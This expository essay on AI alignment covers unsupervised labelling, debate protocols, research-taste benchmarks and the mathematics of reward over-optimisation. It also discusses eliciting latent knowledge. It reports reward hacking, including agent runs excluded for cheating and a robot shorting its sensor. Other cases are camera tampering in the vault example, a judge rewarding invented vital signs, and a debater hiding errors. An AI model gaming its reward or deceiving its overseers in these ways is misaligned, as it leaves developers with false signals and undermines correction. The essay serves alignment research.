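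| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | Conflicts | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 0.9 | 0 | −0.32 |
| False, false, true | 0.5 | 0 | −2.08 |
| True, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −2.15 |

The third row has two conflicts because the formula counts the clashing pair once in each order. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one label at a time.

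In one test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct labels, while human annotators reached about 60%. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on annotators' opinions. This is good evidence that a model can track a fact more accurately than human raters do. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used ICM to build a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels, but those scores came from another reward model.

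ICM did no better than chance when the researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems suggested that preference. ICM can recover only concepts already prominent in the model, which learned them from human writing. If most people who write about a subject share an error, the labels that fit together best may well contain it. A reader can use astrologers' rules, for instance, to predict many of their verdicts from the others. Haugeland's observers also relied on findings that fit together, but they made those findings by walking up to the cow, whereas ICM takes every label from one model.

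*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains theoretically why the method works as well as it does. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours, which is high when the pretrained model could describe them briefly. Preferring such behaviours prevents the model from overfitting to a few labels. The argument assumes that the pretrained model is the best practical approximation to the process that generates the data. This assumption is plausible for common misconceptions, which people have written about at length, but much less so for a philosophical question that everyone has misunderstood.

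### Why an honest debater might win

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge's ruling supplies the reward for both. If valid steps lead from the premises to a false conclusion, some premise must be false, so an opponent can point to it and the judge has to examine only that premise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined dispute about a large change to a program. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the argument narrows until the only question left is which version of a library the program uses. A person can look that up without reading the program. If each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step.

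Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Model judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable evidence. A debate about ethics may have no such text to quote.

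A dishonest debater can also hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose she says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but neither can find it, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which.

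Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with this. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. She gains reward in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction, and loses reward in proportion to it if she is wrong. Human judgment settles the last round. Suppose one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor, and Bob gives each range a 10% chance. If Alice can't tell which range it is, she will probably pick one where Bob is off by only 0.1, and by 0.01 after another round, so hiding the error earns her very little.

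The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate and $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to doubts about its subclaims. Against any Alice, Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small margin that Bob can reduce by doing more work. Alice therefore gains by being right more often, and a low average payoff warns developers that training has failed.

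An honest Alice can succeed only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a 25% doubt about each of those studies could at worst remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its premises, a 10% doubt about each could add up to certainty that one of them is false, so $\rho$ is 10. With $d = 2$, Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/64 for the drug and only 1/1,000 for the ten premises. Unstable arguments lose even when they are correct, because accepting them would mean also accepting incorrect arguments that look the same. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and the corrected theorem dates from July 2026.

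Each round can also have only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

In the last round of a debate, the reward again depends on the judge's endorsement. The theorem treats human judgment as an oracle, so the "correct" answer is whatever follows from the judge's answers to the simplest questions. This is harmless when such a question is which version of a library is installed. But a philosophical debate may end by asking whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and then the judge's opinion counts as the truth.

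### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by a model. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then revise their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

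Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. Models agreed with them about 41% to 60% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest. Fable 5 matched the preferences on about 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it matched only about a quarter of the other 18. When both proposals answer the same question, models tend to favour the one that answers it more directly, although the instructions tell them not to. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite leading on tests of practical tasks, so success on checkable work had not made their judgments match these researchers'.

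With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the lowest score, about 41%, may be due to chance. Or the model may consistently prefer something the researchers marked down.

The answer key is itself expert endorsement, so a perfect score would mean that a model always agreed with one confident researcher, not that it always picked the better proposal. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, all the researchers are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree 77% of the time if each was right about 87% of the time, since $0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$. A model that always identified the better proposal would then score only 87%, and it could score lower if the researchers share mistakes. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 50% would be picking the better proposal only half the time, so errors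 in the answer key would not explain its low score.

From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 9% to one not knowing relevant earlier work, and 23% to different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise. In principle, researchers could settle all of these by reading more carefully or running the experiment. But another 21% came from weighting importance, novelty and ease differently, and there may be no fact about which weights are right.

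The researchers also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Other benchmarks replace the experts' preference with later outcomes. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed proxy. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with what the same research communities published in 2026. Models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. Both measures still depend on what researchers chose to cite or pursue, so they would penalise a good idea that the whole field ignored. However, Hall and Myers mention analyses of "experimental research taste" that put AI above a human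 expert baseline. The contrast with TASTE may mean that models are better at choosing experiments than at judging proposals, or that researchers' preferences are a poor guide to what works. Distinguishing between these explanations would require carrying out the proposals in TASTE.

### Ten failures with a number attached

Models do much better at safety research when a benchmark can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours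 to develop an idea. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of being able to do so. An agent that chooses between philosophical arguments has no such score. Even in this scored task, the agents sometimes pursued the score instead of the goal. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three other projects of this kind and finds that the metrics often failed to capture the intent of the task.

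People also decided what the benchmarks should count as deception or sycophancy. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI systems can take over tasks with a metric to improve, but that human researchers still have to choose which metrics are worth improving. That choice takes research judgment, which TASTE tries to measure.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The results from TASTE and the automated researchers fit that description. But part of the gap may come from how performance is measured, because if a model were better than its judges at an open-ended task, a test graded by those judges could not show it.

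### Testing the judges

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that handing open-ended safety research to AI agents anyway could lead developers to trust a dangerous system, even if no agent was trying to deceive them. Developers would have to combine many results into one overall judgment that a system is safe. Those results may share mistakes, because the agents have the same parameters and training data, and the people who check their work have the same biases. A hundred agreeing results could then be little better than one, as when raters all miss the same hidden gap.

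Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He agrees that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than experiments, and distinguishes judging the finished work from judging the process that produced it. He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to test and improve both kinds of evaluation. For example, researchers could run debates on questions whose answers they know but the judges don't, and see when the judges go wrong.

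This would give developers a measured error rate, but only for questions like those in the test. Philosophy has few hard questions with agreed answers to test on. Researchers could plant a fallacy in an argument and see whether the judges find it, but to plant a false moral premise, they would already need to know which moral premises are false.

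## How optimisation separates an imperfect signal from its standard

Because training changes a model's outputs, a judge or a test suite that was right about 98% of them at the start may be right about far fewer by the end. The mathematics is the same whether the reward comes from a rater or from an external check. We can write the reward as

$$R = S + X$$

where $X$ is the error, which is positive when an output earns more than it deserves.

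### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose $S$ and $X$ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among outputs with reward $r$, the average of $S$ is then $r/2$, so on average half of a high reward comes from merit and half from luck.

A simple way to optimise is to have the model write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The highest of 100 draws from this bell curve averages 2.51. Since $R$ is the sum of two such draws, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, so with $n = 100$ the winner's reward averages $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$ and its $S$ averages half that, about 1.8. If a developer could select on $S$ directly, the winner's $S$ would average 2.5.

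Researchers measure how far optimisation has moved a policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For best-of-$n$ selection, the conventional figure for the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also uses. With 100 answers, the divergence is $4.61 - 0.99 \approx 3.6$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With 10,000 answers, it is 8.2 nats, the reward $R$ averages 5.4 and the merit $S$ averages 2.7. The reward overstates the answer's merit by more than it does with 100 answers, but the merit is still higher.

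Part of this holds generally. If the error is independent of $S$, favouring outputs with higher rewards cannot push the average of $S$ below its starting level, because when two outputs have the same error, the better one gets a higher reward.

### One enormous error

However, independence does not guarantee that $S$ keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

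For example, suppose $S$ still follows the bell curve, but the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. $S$ then averages about 0.8 among outputs with a reward of 5, 0.3 at a reward of 10, 0.15 at 20, and 0.03 at 100. An output with $S = 10$ practically never occurs, but an error of 10 or more occurs once in 100 outputs, so a very high reward almost always comes from a very large error in an otherwise ordinary output. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of $S$ returns to its starting value as the required reward rises, if the error is independent of $S$ and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of $S$.

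Developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy near its starting point. This doesn't rule out the failure, because a policy can exploit enormous errors in the reward while diverging very little. In the example, about one output in a million has a reward above 1,000. A policy that produced such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average reward by about 20 points with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Its average $S$ would hardly change. When the reward is heavy-tailed, any gain in average reward can be achieved by some policy with arbitrarily small divergence. But Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

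If $S$ and the error are independent and both have light tails, as normal distributions do, relaxing the penalty instead raises $S$ without limit, as long as $S$ has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found that their rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. Both models are now old, and a light-tailed reward can still have errors that depend on $S$. A reward with an upper limit, such as one from a test suite that gives 0 or 1, prevents the particular failure that heavy tails can cause.

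### A flaw in one answer per thousand

Errors that favour bad outputs are more dangerous, even when they are small and rare. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Just under half are useless ($S = 0$, $R = 0$), just under half are good ($S = 1$, $R = 1$), and one in 1,000 is useless but contains a trick that earns $R = 2$. In the usual idealisation of RLHF with a KL penalty, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta R}$ and rescales the total to 1, where $\beta$ is again the strength of optimisation. The results are:

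| Strength $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Average $R$ | Average $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 1.86 | 0.14 |

Before training, $R$ and $S$ have a correlation of 0.99. Differentiating the average of $S$ shows why this isn't enough:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[S] = \operatorname{Cov}_\beta(S, R)$$

The covariance is taken over the answers the policy currently gives. Once the average reward passes 1, a good answer earns less than average, so further training makes it rarer.

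The definitions in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) allow for this possibility. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, but it can differ from the true reward by any amount on outputs that this policy seldom produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. By that definition, $\beta = 8$ in the table is reward hacking, but $\beta = 6$ is not, because it only loses earlier gains in true reward.

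A reward model's average error on ordinary outputs therefore reveals little about the policy it will produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that applies to any method of selecting answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting model's answers, and let

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

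measure how much more often a better policy $\pi^*$ gives its answers than the starting model does. Whatever the method, there are cases in which its result falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the better policy always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in 10,000 attempts, $C$ is 10,000 and the shortfall can be 0.25, twenty-five times the typical error. The reward model could be badly wrong about that one answer without its average error showing it.

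Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as the result of the shift in a model's outputs during training, a view they also find in work by Fluri and colleagues. If the reward model cannot represent the raters' judgments exactly, fitting it to the starting model's outputs gives an approximation suited to those outputs. Even unlimited labels on those outputs would not make it the best fit for later ones.

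As well as accuracy, a reward's usefulness depends on how much it varies among the policy's outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when the reward hardly varies, so a less accurate reward model can train it faster.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however training proceeds. They call $R$ and $S$ hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

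$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_S(\pi) < J_S(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the total a policy can expect to earn.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that also gives 1 for the bedroom is not hackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because no choice gets a higher proxy reward than another while leaving fewer rooms clean.

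That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Its expected proxy reward is 0.6, and the expected value of its work is also 0.6. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, its expected proxy reward falls to 0.5, but the expected value of its work rises to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and a set of available policies that includes every small variation on at least one policy. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant, they must rank all the policies in the same order. This is because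 expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

For a finite list of policies, there is a safe proxy that ranks some of them differently than the standard does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. But a language model's probabilities vary continuously, so the finite case gives its developers little reassurance.

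Optimising an imperfect signal can still succeed, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will. In the bell-curve example, an output with $S = 1$ and an error of 3 scores higher on $R$ than an output with $S = 2$ and no error, so $R$ is hackable, yet selecting on $R$ always improved $S$ on average. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They point out that a proxy for dishwashing is hackable if it does not account for a policy that solves climate change, although a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

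### The robot in the shower

A policy might also try to identify false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any reward might be false in any way, the robot cannot tell whether it should shower or bake cakes.

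The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward of a state is $S$ in one world, it is $1 - S$ in the other, and faults in the sensor make the observed rewards identical. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and any gain in true reward in one is an equal loss in the other. So in the worst case, every policy's shortfall from the best policy, called its regret, is at least half the largest regret that any policy can have.

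An agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible even if at most two states have false rewards, because it seeks out the states where the reward is too high. An agent that tries to infer the true reward can do equally badly if it has no independent evidence about those states.

Everitt and colleagues show that such evidence can solve this problem. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most $q$ sources are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of every state when each state is covered either by a source known to be sound or by more than $2q$ sources, since a majority of those must be right. If two sources may be corrupt, five are enough. But a fault that affects many sources at once makes $q$ large. If a hundred raters share one incomplete log, the agent would need more than 200 sources for each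 state.

### Curves that rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly optimisation stops helping. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Then they optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score fitted two formulas:

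$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ (no longer the strength of training) reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gain from best-of-$n$ selection peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and generating more answers than that makes the result worse.

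The gold model stands in for raters, so strictly these curves show $R$ separating from $V$. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on grade-school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. As they selected from more answers, the reward model's score kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell.

Later work has confirmed the general shape more firmly than the exact formulas. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well.

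The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a model in which the merits of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted divergence and $p$ the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

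$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Someone who optimises further than $\log(pM)$ can gain nothing more from the data and risks fitting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, the attainable gain grows slowly with more data. Ignoring $p$ and the constants, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to much smaller reward models. The best attainable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest model, this relationship explained 99% of the variation, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57%. Because $\log M$ fit that model's results almost as well, the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact law.

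### Limiting how far the policy moves

A limit on KL divergence keeps the policy's outputs similar to those on which developers checked the reward. In the table of three kinds of answer, a limit of 0.6 nats would have stopped training near the best point. But KL divergence is an average, so it allows large changes in the probability of a few outputs. Best-of-100 selection, with a divergence of 3.6 nats, can make an output at most 100 times as likely, so a trick that appears once in a million outputs can rise only to one in 10,000. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to the same divergence could use that trick about 30% of the time.

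Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the $\chi^2$ divergence, which depends on the square of the change in each output's probability. The penalty for using the trick 30% of the time is then about 45,000 instead of 3.6. Under their method, an output's probability grows linearly with its reward, not exponentially. In their experiments, their method maintained its accuracy as they drew more answers, whereas best-of-$n$ selection became less accurate.

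Every such limit also restricts good outputs. The starting model was presumably as unlikely to write a valid refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis as to produce many of the tricks that developers want to exclude. Raising the chance of writing the refutation from one in a million to certainty would take 13.8 nats.

Everitt and colleagues analyse another form of restraint, called quantilisation. The agent picks at random among all states with a high reward instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, its average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound assumes that good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

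Stopping early has much the same effect as limiting divergence, but developers have to know when to stop. They can't judge this from the reward, because it keeps rising after $S$ has begun to fall. They need another measure, such as a careful review of a sample of outputs, and it must not share the reward's faults. As a rough guide, the result from Aouad and colleagues implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies allowing about twice the divergence.

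### Several reward models and fresh labels

Averaging several reward models, like averaging raters, reduces only the errors they don't share. In the bell-curve example, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the merit of the best of 100 answers from 1.8 to 2.2. If half of the error's variance is common to all the models, averaging four raises it only to 2.0, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.05. Developers can instead use the lowest of the models' scores, which penalises outputs that the models score differently. Neither method helps with a flaw that every model scores highly, which may well happen when the models are trained on the same raters' judgments.

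Ackermann and colleagues reuse existing labels by retraining the reward model as the policy trains, giving more weight to labelled answers that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved the final policy on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. However, reweighting cannot reveal a trick that does not appear in the labelled answers.

Fresh labels can keep an optimised signal close to its standard if they cover the right outputs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, tested this on trivia questions where the user believes a wrong answer. Optimising the model against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. They then corrected the judge wherever they had a true label. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97%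 of those labels went to correct answers, where there was little to fix. With 256 labels on targeted answers, it was 2.1%.

They choose the targets by working out which outputs the model would produce if optimised against the faulty judge, then giving extra weight to the rarer ones. Their proof that this is the best choice in the worst case assumes the judge is not too far from the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

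The same method worked when a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge gave higher scores to complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues revised its instructions using only eight labelled notes. When those notes came from ordinary outputs, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight notes were targeted, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose slightly to 0.658. The quality scores came from another language model, and physicians might have judged differently. If the scores are right, the judge's errors favoured bad notes, because errors independent of quality could not have pushed quality below its starting level.

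### Whether external checks hold up better

A reward that partly tracks $S$ continues to do so under optimisation as long as higher rewards still go with higher $S$ among the outputs that the *optimised* policy produces. Errors independent of $S$ do no lasting harm if their tails are light. The reward is more likely to keep tracking $S$ if the policy stays close to its starting point, or if designers keep testing the reward on the outputs that training favours.

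A sound proof checker fully meets the condition if the formal statement is right. Unlike any rater, it gives the correct verdict on every proof, however unusual, so developers don't need to limit how far the policy moves.

Test suites are less reliable, but they have an advantage over a reward model because they give only rewards of 0 or 1. In the table of three kinds of answer, $S$ collapsed because the trick received 2 and a good answer only 1. If both had received 1, the same idealised training would have raised $S$ towards 0.998, because good answers and tricks would have grown by the same factor. A reward model can score a persuasive wrong answer above a correct one, but a test suite that accepts all correct programs can at worst score them equally. However, real training does not keep the ratio of good answers to tricks fixed, so a reusable exploit can still spread fastest.

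Measured outcomes can be worse reward signals than raters' scores. A rater who gives scores from 1 to 5 can overrate an output by at most 4 points, but a fitness tracker strapped to a paint shaker has no such limit on the false steps it can record. If developers reward every recorded step, the rewards may have the heavy tail that Kwa and colleagues warn about. Capping the reward at 10,000 steps a day would remove the reason to shake the tracker all night, though an hour on the shaker might still bring the same reward as a long walk.

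External checks that test the standard itself and give a fixed reward for passing therefore meet the condition more often than raters do. For other tasks, a check and a rater may be more useful together, because they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, a program would have to pass the tests and satisfy a maintainer who reads it. A policy trained against both could still eventually learn to fool both.

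## What a trained model learns: the standard or the signal

If a reward $R$ matches the standard $S$ on every output the policy produces in training, over-optimisation can't begin, because the reward has no errors to exploit. The model may still go wrong on new tasks, because a policy that aims at $S$ and a policy that aims at $R$ can behave identically throughout training. "Aims at" here means only that the policy would keep scoring well by that measure where the two differ.

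### Two rewards, one training run

If $p(x)$ is the share of training prompts that are $x$, the policy's average reward and its average score by the standard are

$$J_R(\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) \qquad\quad J_S(\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,S(x,y)$$

If $R(x,y) = S(x,y)$ for every training prompt and every output, then $J_R$ and $J_S$ are the same function of $\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta J_R = \nabla_\theta J_S$. Training on $S$ itself, if that were possible, would therefore produce the same updates and the same final model. In practice, $R$ and $S$ only need to agree on the sampled outputs, because training estimates the gradient from those.

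Suppose two policies, one aiming at $S$ and the other at $R$, both give a fully rewarded answer to every training prompt. Neither can get a higher reward, so the gradient is zero for both, and if training reaches either policy, it will stay there.

The policy that training produces depends on the starting parameters, the network's design, the order of the examples and anything else that favours some rules over others when all of them fit the data. Researchers call this tendency inductive bias. Kripke's point that any finite set of examples fits many rules applies here, but developers can test a trained network on cases where $S$ and $R$ differ, if they can find any.

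### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem of this kind. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor model forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and a planning algorithm looks for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show a safe diamond whatever has happened to the real one.

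The predictor's internal state may well encode that someone has tampered with a camera, because this helps it predict the video. Developers therefore train a second model, the reporter, to read this state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers, using situations simple enough for them to understand.

Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of these questions correctly. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe.

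| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (in training) | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view (in training) | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera (new) | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

The first two rows can't separate the reporters, and the third is the case for which developers wanted a reporter.

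Labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 1,000 situations and a doctored video fools them in ten, the human simulator scores 1,000 points and the direct translator scores 990. More careful labelling would remove the ten mistakes, but the two would then only tie.

Developers could try to break the tie by rewarding some other feature of the reporter, such as simplicity. But a direct translator has to connect human words to the predictor's representation of the world, which may be nothing like ours, so a model of human beliefs could be simpler. Another idea was to favour reporters whose answers vary more, for example because they are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick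 one of the possible worlds that fit the video. If the video left a 10% chance that the diamond had gone, this reporter would say "No" about a tenth of the time, whether or not the diamond was there. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this randomised version is too.

These are worst-case arguments, so they show that a training method doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, not that it would usually produce a dishonest one.

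### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have long discussed a similar question about animals. When a fly passes a frog, the fly reflects light, a small dark shape moves across the frog's retina, certain neurons fire, and the frog snaps. If every small dark moving thing in the pond is a fly, each link in this causal chain is present whenever the others are. Which link does the firing represent? A frog that snaps at a flying speck of grit has made a mistake if the firing represents a fly, but is only unlucky if it represents a small dark moving thing.

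The vault has the same kind of causal chain. The diamond affects the light, which affects the camera image, which affects a person's belief, which affects the label and therefore the reward. In the training examples, all of these are consistent with each other.

A popular answer, teleosemantics, appeals to history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because that is what helped earlier animals survive. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of this idea. Frogs kept their habit of snapping at dark specks because the specks were usually flies, which frogs eat. So catching a fly counts as success, and catching grit does not.

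Jerry Fodor objected that evolutionary history can't determine whether a frog's snap is aimed at flies or at specks. If all the specks were flies, natural selection favoured frogs that snapped at specks exactly as much as frogs that snapped at flies. The usual reply is that the habit persisted because it brought in food. A frog that caught food of some other shape would still have eaten, while a frog that caught only grit would have starved.

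This reply awkwardly implies that in RLHF, approval rather than truth kept the policy's habits going. Raters would have rewarded a false answer they believed but not a true answer they disbelieved. Someone who thinks training selects for truth could answer that the same reasoning would make frogs represent their blood sugar, which is even more closely tied to their survival than the fly is, and we don't usually say that they do. If raters mostly approved answers because the answers were true, truth also helps explain why the policy's habits persisted.

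### What feedback selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend the view that training can select for truth. They ask how a language model's internal states could be about anything outside language, and give two conditions for this from mainstream theories of representation. The state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution or learning must have selected the state because it carries that information.

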